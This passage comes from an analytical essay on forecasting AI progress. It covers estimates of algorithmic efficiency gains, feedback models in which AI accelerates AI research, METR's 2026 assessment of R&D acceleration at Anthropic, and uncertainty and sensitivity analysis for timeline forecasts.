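C is training compute, and a larger α means extra compute reduces the error faster. The estimated α is 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.089 for a Transformer built with early methods. To match a Transformer trained with C FLOP, an LSTM would need compute in proportion to C^(0.089/0.067), or C^1.33. The ratio of LSTM compute to Transformer compute therefore grows as C^0.33, roughly doubling with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

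They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their assumed training budget for 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to Transformers makes training 352x more efficient. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, contributes another 3.7x, and this gain also grows with scale. Everything else contributes 2.6x. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year, and on a logarithmic scale the change from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for 72% of the total. The remaining gap of 6.5x could come from better data, many small innovations or an error in the exponents.

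None of the LSTM runs used more than 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation extends about five orders of magnitude beyond the data. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the curve fixed to their measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930x. LSTMs might also scale better than the experiments suggest, because researchers have spent years learning how to train large Transformers and have made no similar effort for LSTMs.

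In earlier research, one study of speech models also found that Transformers gain more from scale than LSTMs, but several comparisons of other architectures found almost no difference in scaling exponents. The claim that gains depend on scale is therefore better supported for the change from LSTMs to Transformers than for algorithmic progress in general. That change and Chinchilla scaling still made up most of the gain in every variation that Gundlach and colleagues tried. On this account, progress consists of a few large steps, whose benefits grow with scale, and many small improvements.

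### A multiplier that contains compute

The equation for effective compute treats physical compute and the algorithmic multiplier as independent. If the multiplier grows with scale, the equation becomes

effective compute = C × M(C)

where M(C) is the gain in efficiency at C FLOP. For the change from LSTMs to early Transformers, M grows as C^0.33. Suppose developers stopped inventing methods in 2018 and merely increased training compute 5x a year. Measured against LSTMs, their algorithms would still seem to improve by 5^0.33 a year, or 1.7x.

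Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example. They imagine a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers that use no new methods. Efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers. Both figures are correct, so an annual rate means little without its reference algorithm, which has to match the one assumed in the compute requirement.

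The dependence matters most if growth in compute slows. Suppose measured algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, with a factor of 1.7x from using more compute and the remaining 1.76x from new methods. If compute growth falls from 5x to 1.4x a year, the part due to scale falls from 1.7x to 1.12x, and the algorithmic factor drops to about 2x. Effective compute then grows 2.8x a year, rather than the 4.2x forecast by keeping the factor at 3x. Closing a gap of six orders of magnitude would take 13.6 years instead of 9.6, and longer still if scarcer compute also slowed research, which this calculation leaves out.

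Small developers benefit less from algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of perhaps 20x at 10^16 FLOP, less than the 32x that a decade of Moore's law would give.

### How much of it is better data?

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that "algorithmic progress" is the wrong name for the gains that remain after forecasters account for compute, because most of them come from better training data. Developers once trained on barely filtered text from the web. They now filter it heavily, pay experts to write more, and generate synthetic data with other models.

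Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by experiment. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they took one published model recipe and one public collection of text, then trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. From 2019 to 2025, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. Moving from the oldest recipe and data to the newest improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, with a one-standard-deviation range of 1.49x to 1.65x.

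That compounds to about 15-fold over six years, well short of the 44-fold from multiplying the two separate gains. Patel and Han found little interaction between models and data in the benchmark scores, but the efficiency gains evidently do not multiply. A forecaster who measured the gains separately and multiplied them would overestimate progress, as with the ablations of Gundlach and colleagues.

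The experiment probably understates progress at the frontier. It leaves out synthetic data and post-training, and some methods help only with long texts or very large models. But filtering may matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Patel and Han add that many improvements to models were valuable because they made larger training runs possible. Methods that keep a large run stable can look worthless in a small experiment, yet growth in physical compute depends on them. The usual equation would count that contribution as part of hardware and spending.

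### The 2026 debate over what to count

*AI software progress*, a page by Epoch AI, counts better data and training techniques along with better algorithms. That is reasonable for a forecast, since anything that reduces the FLOP needed for a given capability brings forward the date when that capability is expected. But it creates a problem with distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the compute. Researchers usually leave the teacher's compute out of the total, so the saving looks like a pure gain in efficiency.

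Ho and colleagues excluded models they knew to be distilled, to isolate the effect of each model's own training run. Scher included them because developers who are catching up will use existing models whenever they can. Each choice fit the question being asked. Distillation should matter less at the frontier, because training on the output of today's best system can bring a model to that system's level with relatively little compute, but does not by itself take it further.

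*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, uses a narrower definition of algorithmic progress. It estimates that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. Longer context windows, which let a model work with more text at once, also matter, but the essay doesn't estimate how much. Faster code and better use of chips can save a lot on a particular setup, but these gains are limited because a chip can't exceed its peak speed.

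The essay also suggests that some high estimates count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and utilization falls from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. If its engineers restore utilization to 60%, they could claim a gain of 1.5x. A forecaster who already assumes 60% when estimating physical compute would count that gain again. The essay conjectures that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, included such gains when he guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about 4x a year.

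As a check, the essay looks at nanochat, a small language model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy. Nanochat cost $73 to train and matches GPT-2, which cost OpenAI about $43,000 to train in 2019. The essay attributes this 600-fold saving to four factors, with rough guesses of 6x for hardware, 5x for learning algorithms, 2.5x for faster code and 8x for data. Without hardware, the saving is 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9x a year. This is close to Patel and Han's small-scale result, though it measures dollars instead of FLOP.

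### Post-training and inference

The largest gap in the evidence is on post-training. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning models gained roughly 10x in efficiency on science and mathematics tests, but this was a single step, which doesn't show how often such steps will come. To estimate that, researchers would need to know how much compute companies use for post-training, and the companies publish little about it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* says that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models, but describes the data on its scaling as thin.

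For inference, Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13x a year. That rate is unsuitable for a training forecast, because prices also reflect cheaper hardware, competition and distillation. After removing the effects of hardware and competition, another study by Gundlach and colleagues found that inference algorithms improved about 3x a year. This matches the 3x for pre-training, but that may be a coincidence. The essay on the nature of progress attributes most of the inference gain to distillation, which has much less to do with the efficiency of frontier training. Tadepalli combines the 3x for inference with three training estimates, but gives half the weight to inference, and gets 2.5x a year with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x.

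### A defensible range

The estimates differ less once one compares what they measure:

| Source | What it measures | Central estimate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pre-training of small models, including data | 1.57x | 1.49x to 1.65x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training, extrapolated to 2023 scale | 2.1x | about 1.8x to 2.6x |
| Epoch AI's 2024 study | Pre-training of published models | 3x | 1.5x to 64x |
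| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, across benchmarks | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10x | 2x to 50x |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models | 16x to 60x | 2x to 200x |

Some of the ranges are statistical intervals and others are personal judgments, so they are not equivalent. The range for Gundlach and colleagues reflects only the 25% change in the exponents.

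For the largest training runs, a defensible estimate is that algorithmic efficiency improves 2x to 10x a year, with a middle value of 4x or 5x. The controlled experiments give a rate slightly below 2x, but they omit post-training, synthetic data and most gains from scale, so the true rate at the frontier is probably higher. Central estimates above 10x describe how fast developers catch up with existing capabilities. Even 10x is hard to reconcile with the technical record, as Ho concedes. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10x a year would make the newer methods about a million times more efficient, although the two models have broadly similar designs. A forecast should still give some probability to values outside the range.

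With Genewein and colleagues' annual growth factors of 1.5x for hardware and 2.5x for spending, closing a gap of six orders of magnitude would take 6.9 years at the bottom of this range and 3.8 years at the top. The lower half of the range is the better choice for a forecaster who expects compute growth to slow, because part of the measured progress came from scaling up.

Some of the missing evidence would be cheap to collect. At the 4.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar that an H800 delivers, a training run of 10^21 FLOP costs about $2,200. LSTMs would cost more because they use modern chips less efficiently, but a university could still afford to compare them with Transformers at 1,000 or more times the scale that Gundlach and colleagues reached. If the Transformer's advantage stopped growing within that range, much of their explanation for the 22,000x figure would fail. Repeating Patel and Han's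 experiment with larger models and synthetic data would show whether the gains from data also depend on scale. For post-training, outside researchers can do little until AI companies publish how much compute they use, ideally for successive models that reach the same score.

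## What happens when the drivers depend on one another?

A forecaster who multiplies growth in compute by growth in algorithmic efficiency assumes that each would continue if the other stopped. On that assumption, algorithms would keep improving 3x a year even if developers stopped buying chips. Past data can't show whether this is true, because compute and algorithmic efficiency have both grown at fairly steady rates for more than a decade.

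There are good reasons to doubt that the drivers are independent. Experiments take compute, so a slowdown in compute should slow algorithmic progress too. But AI systems do a growing part of AI research, so progress could speed up as the systems improve.

Suppose physical compute grows 4x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, and then compute growth falls to 2x, which is half as fast in orders of magnitude. The forecast depends heavily on what happens to the algorithms:

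| Scenario | Compute | Algorithms | OOM per year | Years to close a gap of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 4x | 3x | 1.08 | 5.6 |
| Compute slows, algorithms do not | 2x | 3x | 0.78 | 7.7 |
| Algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 2x | 1.7x | 0.54 | 11.1 |

With independent drivers, the slowdown costs about two years. If algorithmic growth halves as well, it costs five and a half.

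### An equation for research

Forecasters describe both effects with an equation adapted from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation:

S'/S = R × S^(−β)

S is algorithmic efficiency and S' is the amount it rises per year, so S'/S is its proportional growth rate. R is research effort, which can include people, experiments and AI systems. The last term, S^(−β), represents ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0, ideas get no harder to find, and constant effort produces constant exponential growth. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same effort produces. A team of constant size that took one year to double efficiency would need two years for the next doubling and four for the one after that.

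Efficiency (S) can keep growing at a steady rate only if research effort (R) grows too. The growth rate of S then settles at the growth rate of R divided by β. Some versions raise R to a power λ, because doubling the effort may not double the results, and the growth rate of S then settles at λ/β times that of R. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate this ratio at about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency, research staff and experimental compute have all roughly tripled each year.

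### If research runs on compute

The equation predicts a slowdown if R consists mainly of experiments. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) work out how this would affect the time horizons measured by METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task that AI agents can complete in half of their attempts, and it doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

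Their model has two assumptions. The time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A. Efficiency in turn improves according to the research equation, with experimental compute E as the only input:

Y = F(A × C)

A'/A ∝ E^λ × A^(−β)

If experimental compute grows faster than algorithms can keep up with, the right-hand side of the second equation rises and algorithmic progress accelerates. Eventually it reaches λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that this adjustment has a half-life of months at current growth rates, so they ignore it. They then assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of total research and development (R&D) compute. If the time horizon is a power of effective compute, with exponent γ, the result is

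growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

where both growth rates are logarithmic. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. A forecaster doesn't need to know γ, λ or β separately, because the ratio of past horizon growth to past compute growth already combines them.

To estimate that ratio, Whitfill and colleagues constructed a time series of OpenAI's R&D compute from 2018 to 2025, using its nonprofit tax filings and Epoch AI's estimates of its spending. They had to guess which chips OpenAI used, what it paid for them and how fully it used them. Compute and the time horizon both rose in nearly straight lines on a logarithmic scale.

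A test of whether γ stays constant compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope for all 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark, explained 91% of the remaining variation. This rose to 95% after adjusting for the balance between model size and training data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

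This support is limited because the test covers only two families, and Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly. The curve also flattens somewhat for the largest models. The same slope implies that algorithmic efficiency improves about 3.5x a year, which is within the 2x to 10x range that other evidence supports, but the 95% interval is wide, from 1.9x to 37x.

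### A seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's spending forecasts through 2030, as reported by The Information, and assumed that growth would stay at its 2029–2030 rate afterward. In this scenario, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI agents reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% success rate seven years later than the old trend implies.

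The harder milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress toward it comes after the slowdown. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due one year later would arrive one year late, and one due five years later would arrive five years late. The delays would be longer still if the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real. In a version of the model that includes the flattening, week-long tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

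The assumption that only experiments limit research has little effect on the result. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to their model, with their number still growing at the old rate, halving compute growth cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

The assumption that training and experiments take constant shares of R&D compute is more likely to fail, as GPT-5's smaller training run illustrates. An appendix gives a formula for the error that results when the shares change. If training takes 10% of R&D compute, experiments take 90% and λ/β is 0.95, the error in the growth of effective compute is about 0.8 times the gap between the growth rates of training and experimental compute. If training compute grew 0.3 orders of magnitude a year more slowly than experimental compute, the model would overestimate the growth of effective compute by 0.24 orders of magnitude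 a year.

Experiments could also become a tighter limit as models grow. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the possibility that researchers have to test new methods at close to the scale of the largest training run. The number of tests a company can run is then its research compute divided by the compute for one frontier run. If research gets 90% of the company's compute and the frontier run gets 10%, it can run nine tests. If researchers could learn as much from experiments a thousandth of the size, it could run 9,000. Better algorithms don't raise either number, because they reduce the compute needed for the experiment and the frontier run by the same proportion.

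### Should the trend line follow time or compute?

Some forecasters prefer to extrapolate the time horizon over calendar time rather than over compute. They agree that the trend would break if investment stopped or if AI greatly accelerated research, but until then they expect a straight line over time to predict better. They give computer chips as an example. In an informal comparison ending in 2010, cumulative investment predicted chip progress better than current revenue and investment did, and the calendar year predicted it slightly better still. Many influences push such a trend up or down, and they may roughly cancel out unless one of them becomes very large.

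It is hard to explain why a large cut in investment would end the trend if a moderate cut would not even slow it. Chips may also be a poor comparison, because manufacturers learn partly by producing more of them, whereas a model's capability depends on the scale of its training. When compute grows at a steady rate, capability plotted against time looks almost the same as capability plotted against the logarithm of compute. A good fit to time in those years is therefore little evidence of what will happen when compute growth changes. The compute-based model is the better guide to that case, though the exact proportionality in Whitfill and colleagues' result depends on their assumptions.

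### If AI does the research

Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules out a software-only singularity, a self-reinforcing acceleration in algorithmic progress without growth in compute. To allow for one, a forecaster has to let R depend on the quality of AI systems.

Suppose AI systems do all the research and R grows as S^k. The research equation becomes

S'/S ∝ S^(k − β)

If k is larger than β, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before. With k − β = 0.5, each takes 71% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes one year, infinitely many would fit into about three and a half years, so the equation must stop applying before then. With k − β = −0.5, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, and progress slows even though AI does all the work.

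By a simple argument, k could be about 1. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Forethought, a research organization, expects that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate implies a β of about 1. If k is also 1, progress would be on the boundary between acceleration and slowdown, so even a small error in β would change the forecast.

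That estimate may also be too favorable. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the data on returns to research come from a period when compute was growing rapidly. Since the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, part of the apparent return to research may come from the growth in compute and would disappear if that growth stopped.

Running more copies of an AI helps less when it can do only some of the work. Tadepalli separates efficiency, which determines how much AI labor the available chips can supply, from capability, the share of research tasks AI can do. Research effort becomes high only when both are high, because otherwise people remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI doesn't do. It is unknown whether compute would be a bottleneck. According to Cunningham and colleagues, existing estimates of how easily researchers can substitute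 labor for experimental compute are inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strongly gains in AI capability must feed back into research for progress to accelerate without growth in compute or staff. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. A 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency (one natural-log unit) raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. This is roughly 60% of the required strength, but they think the effect has been growing.

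The feedback could also produce a temporary spurt. If AI is good mainly at making code run faster, for example, progress will slow once programs approach the chips' peak speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, and less with designing new architectures. Still, in a July 2026 note for METR, two of them wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

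### Models with investment and automation in the loop

A full forecast also has to account for where the money comes from. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, published by Open Philanthropy, was an early attempt to connect investment, automation and research. In the model, investment pays for chips and for research into better hardware and software. Separate research equations determine how quickly chips and algorithms improve. Chip spending and these improvements together set the supply of effective compute, which determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform.

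Automation then feeds back into the model, because AI labor adds to research effort, which raises R in both equations, and to economic output, which leaves more to invest. Investors also put a larger share of output into AI once AI has proved valuable. Davidson used the model to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to perform 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Because growth changes along the way, the model has to simulate each step from the one before.

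Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, has a similar loop in three modules. The first converts investment into effective compute, through spending on chips and on hardware and software research. The second converts effective compute into automation. More training compute lets AI perform more kinds of tasks, and more inference compute supplies more AI workers for each task. The third calculates economic output, some of which is reinvested in AI. GATE also includes costs of expanding quickly, which limit how fast the economy can build data centers.

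Davidson specifies a rule for how investment responds to progress, whereas in GATE an imaginary planner chooses saving and investment to maximize people's consumption over time. In the basic version, this planner knows in advance what AI will be worth, so investment can rise before any company has revenue to justify it. Users can instead have investors learn from results as they arrive, which may slow investment.

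Both models remove the assumption of independent trends but need many more numbers, including the pace of automation and how easily AI labor can replace human labor. *GATE* still represents algorithmic progress as a single multiplier that is the same at every scale, and it leaves out the supply of training data. A simulation can therefore give an internally consistent account of how the assumptions interact, even though little evidence supports some of them.

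### METR's measurements at Anthropic

In November 2026, after an eleven-week investigation, the outside evaluator METR reported that the feedback was already large at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on staffing, training compute and the performance of released and unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its previous pace, and they were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

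Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

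Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers. The redactions include key intermediate measurements, forecasts, details of bottlenecks and estimates of algorithmic progress. A forecaster would need the estimates of algorithmic progress to put the acceleration into the research equation, and without them the case for AI as the main cause depends on METR's judgment.

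### How much faster is twice as fast?

Scores on the ECI rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so doubling the pace of progress requires squaring the annual growth factor of effective compute. If effective compute had been growing 12x a year (1.08 orders of magnitude), it would have to grow 144x a year (2.16 orders of magnitude). With physical compute still growing 4x a year, algorithms would have to improve 36x a year instead of 3x, which is 3.3 times as fast in orders of magnitude.

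Cotra (2026) makes a similar calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, a post on her blog *Planned Obsolescence*. She now works at METR but had no part in the assessment. She estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be 2 to 3 times as fast, allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration. She assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, so that research output grows with the square root of labor. AI would therefore have to multiply researchers' work by 4 to 9 to produce that speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, which raises her estimate to about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

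If research needed experiments in fixed proportion to labor, extra labor could not have doubled progress while compute kept growing at the old rate. If AI really caused the speedup, METR's finding is evidence against the strictest version of a compute bottleneck, and so against the main model of Whitfill and colleagues. Compute still matters, though. In Cotra's calculation, halving experimental compute would cut research output by about 30%.

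### Can the acceleration be extrapolated?

Cotra thinks the speed-up could compound, and she writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project revised their forecasts within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), they calculate that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Their simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to the middle of 2028, and some of these extrapolations assume no further acceleration.

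Nostalgebraist doubts that AI-assisted research caused Anthropic's speedup in late 2025. A later post in the long-running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) notes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Few people credited AI-assisted research for that change, since coding agents were still weak. Anthropic's scores sped up by about the same factor, but not until late 2025. Each company's rate of progress doubled once, so Anthropic may simply have benefited later from large-scale training on reasoning.

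This would also help explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers. It fits METR's view that factors besides AI contributed to the change in late 2025, but not its view that AI is responsible for most of the acceleration now. Anthropic redacted the evidence for the latter view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that public models alone could suggest a single step up with the release of Claude Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make a one-time jump less plausible. The unreleased models are weaker evidence against Nostalgebraist's proposal of a lasting change in slope.

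The research equation shows why the cause matters so much for a forecast. Suppose AI raised research effort 3.3-fold once and effort then went back to growing 3x a year. With β at 1, algorithmic progress would surge, then slow to its old rate as ideas became harder to find. Efficiency would end up at 3.3 times its old trend, so effective compute would reach a given level only about six months earlier. To sustain the doubled pace, research effort would have to keep growing 36x a year. Hiring cannot achieve that, so AI's contribution would have to keep increasing rapidly.

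If better reasoning training caused the change, Anthropic's scores should keep rising along roughly the same line over the next year, as OpenAI's did after 2024. If AI's contribution is compounding, the line should steepen again without a matching increase in compute, and so should the lines of other companies that use AI heavily in their research.

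## How should uncertainty and sensitivity analysis be carried out?

Nobody knows whether the acceleration at Anthropic will last, and the growth rates of hardware, spending and algorithmic efficiency are also uncertain. A forecaster has to include these uncertainties when calculating the forecast date. An uncertainty analysis calculates the spread of possible answers. A sensitivity analysis works out how much of that spread comes from each input, so researchers know what to measure better. Many modellers confuse the two. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2019), in *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers that used the term "sensitivity analysis" and found that 24 contained only an uncertainty analysis.

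### A worked example

The example below uses the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues. The standard deviations, which measure the typical size of an error, are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Driver | OOM per year | Standard deviation | Growth factor, one standard deviation either way | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 0.18 | 0.03 | 1.4x to 1.6x | 1.8% |
| Spending | 0.40 | 0.10 | 2.0x to 3.1x | 19.6% |
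| Algorithms | 0.48 | 0.20 | 1.9x to 4.8x | 78.6% |
| Effective compute | 1.05 | 0.23 | 6.7x to 18.9x | 100% |

If the three errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

0.03² + 0.10² + 0.20² = 0.0009 + 0.0100 + 0.0400 = 0.0509

The standard deviation of the total is the square root of 0.0509, or 0.23. Adding the standard deviations would give 0.33, which is too high because independent errors partly cancel.

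Squaring the errors makes the largest one dominate. Algorithms account for about 79% of the variance even though their standard deviation is only twice that of spending. If researchers measured hardware growth perfectly, the standard deviation of the total would hardly change. If they halved the error for algorithms, the total's standard deviation would fall from 0.23 to 0.14.

With real data, a forecaster can get a standard deviation from a published interval by converting its ends to orders of magnitude (OOM) and dividing the width by the number of standard deviations it spans. For a normal distribution, that number is about 3.3 for a 90% interval and 2.6 for an 80% interval. Epoch AI's 90% interval for growth in the price-performance of AI chips, 36% to 66% a year, runs from 0.13 to 0.22 OOM, so its standard deviation is 0.026, close to the invented 0.03. If the range of 2x to 10x a year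 for algorithms is read as an 80% interval, its standard deviation is 0.27, so the invented 0.20 is somewhat low.

### Why late dates spread out further than early ones

At a growth rate of 1.05 orders of magnitude per year, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude takes 5.7 years to close. Growth one standard deviation faster shortens the wait by 1.0 year, to 4.7 years, while growth one standard deviation slower lengthens it by 1.6 years, to 7.3. At two standard deviations the range is 4.0 to 10.0 years, and the asymmetry is much larger. The range is skewed because the wait is the gap divided by the growth rate, so the same error in the rate changes the wait more when growth is slow.

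The skew doesn't affect the median, since the middle growth rate always gives the middle wait. But the mean is larger than the median and can be unstable, because a few simulated futures with almost no growth have waits of centuries. In some draws growth may be negative, and then the supply never reaches the requirement. A forecaster should therefore report the median and some percentiles, and separately report the probability that the requirement is never met.

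### What if the errors go together?

The errors may well be correlated, since slower spending would also slow algorithmic progress by leaving less compute for experiments, making the estimates for both too high. If all three errors were fully correlated, they would have the same sign and the same size relative to their standard deviations. The standard deviations would then add up to 0.33, and the one-deviation range for the wait would widen from 4.7–7.3 years to 4.3–8.3.

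In between, the variance of the total is

Var(g) = σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + 2(ρ₁₂σ₁σ₂ + ρ₁₃σ₁σ₃ + ρ₂₃σ₂σ₃)

where each σ is a standard deviation and each ρ is a correlation between −1 and 1. If every correlation is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.28.

Correlations can also be negative. Suppose a forecaster credits the gain from 8-bit training to algorithms when it belongs to hardware. The estimate for algorithms is then too high and the estimate for hardware too low, but the total is right. A correlation of −0.5 between spending and algorithms would reduce the standard deviation of the total from 0.23 to 0.18. When good data exist for a total, it can therefore be safer to estimate it directly than to build it up from parts that are hard to separate.

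Tadepalli draws six inputs independently, arguing that they come from unrelated data sources. This is reasonable for measurement errors, but a recession or a war over Taiwan would change several growth rates at once, and such events may matter more for a forecast.

### Adding an uncertain requirement

So far the gap has been exactly 6. Suppose now that the requirement has a standard deviation of 2 orders of magnitude, again an invented figure. If its error is independent of the growth rate, the standard deviation of the wait is approximately

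σ_T = √[(σ_D/g)² + (D × σ_g/g²)²]

where σ_D is the standard deviation of the gap and σ_g that of the growth rate. JCGM (2023), an international committee that writes guides on measurement, calls the general rule behind this formula the law of propagation of uncertainty. The first term is the contribution of the requirement, and the second is the contribution of the growth rate.

| Gap (OOM) | Wait (years) | Error from the requirement (years) | Error from the growth rate (years) | Combined error (years) |
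|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 9 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 11.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 14.3 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 3.6 |

An error in the requirement shifts the wait by the same amount whatever the gap. An error in the growth rate changes the time needed for every order of magnitude, so its effect grows with the gap. The two contribute equally when D = g × σ_D/σ_g, a gap of about 9.3 orders of magnitude. The requirement contributes more of the variance at smaller gaps (about 71% at a gap of 6), and the growth rate contributes more at larger ones. If the errors in the three growth rates are fully correlated, the crossover falls to a gap of 6.4.

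Whether the requirement or the growth rate is the weaker part of a forecast therefore depends on how far away the target is, and can change as developers approach it.

### An unknown rate or a series of shocks?

A growth rate can be uncertain because nobody knows its long-run value, or because it varies from year to year. These two kinds of uncertainty have very different effects on a long forecast.

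Suppose growth is constant but the forecaster has the rate wrong by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. The error repeats every year, so after nine years the forecast of effective compute is wrong by 9 × 0.23, or about 2 orders of magnitude. Now suppose the forecaster knows the long-run rate exactly, but each year's growth differs from it by a random shock with a standard deviation of 0.23, because of a delayed chip or an unusually good year for research. Good and bad years partly cancel, so the error grows only with the square root of time. After nine years its standard deviation is 3 × 0.23, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

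If the growth trend is uncertain, the forecaster should draw one growth rate for each simulation run and keep it, adding yearly shocks separately. Drawing a new rate each year treats uncertainty about the trend as a series of shocks, which makes the range much too narrow. For a gap of 6, an unknown constant rate gives the wait a standard deviation of about 1.2 years, while yearly shocks of the same size give it about half a year.

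Real forecasts contain both kinds of error. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015) models technologies as random walks around a steady trend, each with its own rate of improvement and its own volatility. If the forecaster estimates the trend from m years of data, the variance of the error τ years ahead is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term comes from accumulating shocks, which would remain even if the forecaster had unlimited data. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, and it becomes the larger of the two once the forecast extends further ahead than the data extend back. Epoch AI's series on chips covers three years, so beyond three years ahead, the main worry is that the estimated trend is wrong. More frequent measurements within those three years would not help much, since in this model the estimated trend depends only on the first and last values.

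### Monte Carlo simulation

The formulas above work for simple models with fairly small errors, while Monte Carlo simulation works for almost any model. The forecaster gives each input a probability distribution, draws one value from each, calculates the wait and repeats this thousands of times. Sorting the results gives the median and the percentiles.

In the worked example, with normal distributions, independent errors and a gap of 6 plus or minus 2, the median wait is 5.7 years and the middle 80% of draws fall between 3.1 and 9.2 years. About 7% of the draws exceed ten years, or 12% if the growth rates are fully correlated.

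Leaving an input as a point estimate removes its uncertainty from the answer. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* criticises Cotra's single numbers for price-performance, algorithmic progress and spending for this reason. A reader correctly replied that adding the missing uncertainty would also make very early dates more likely, but because of the skew, it raises the chance of late dates more. In the worked example, letting the growth rate vary instead of fixing it at 1.05 raises the chance of a wait over ten years from 1% to 7%, but the chance of a wait under three years only from 8% to 9%.

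Increasing the number of draws improves only the numerical precision of the results. A probability p estimated from N independent draws has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/N], which is about a quarter of a percentage point when p is 7% and N is 10,000.

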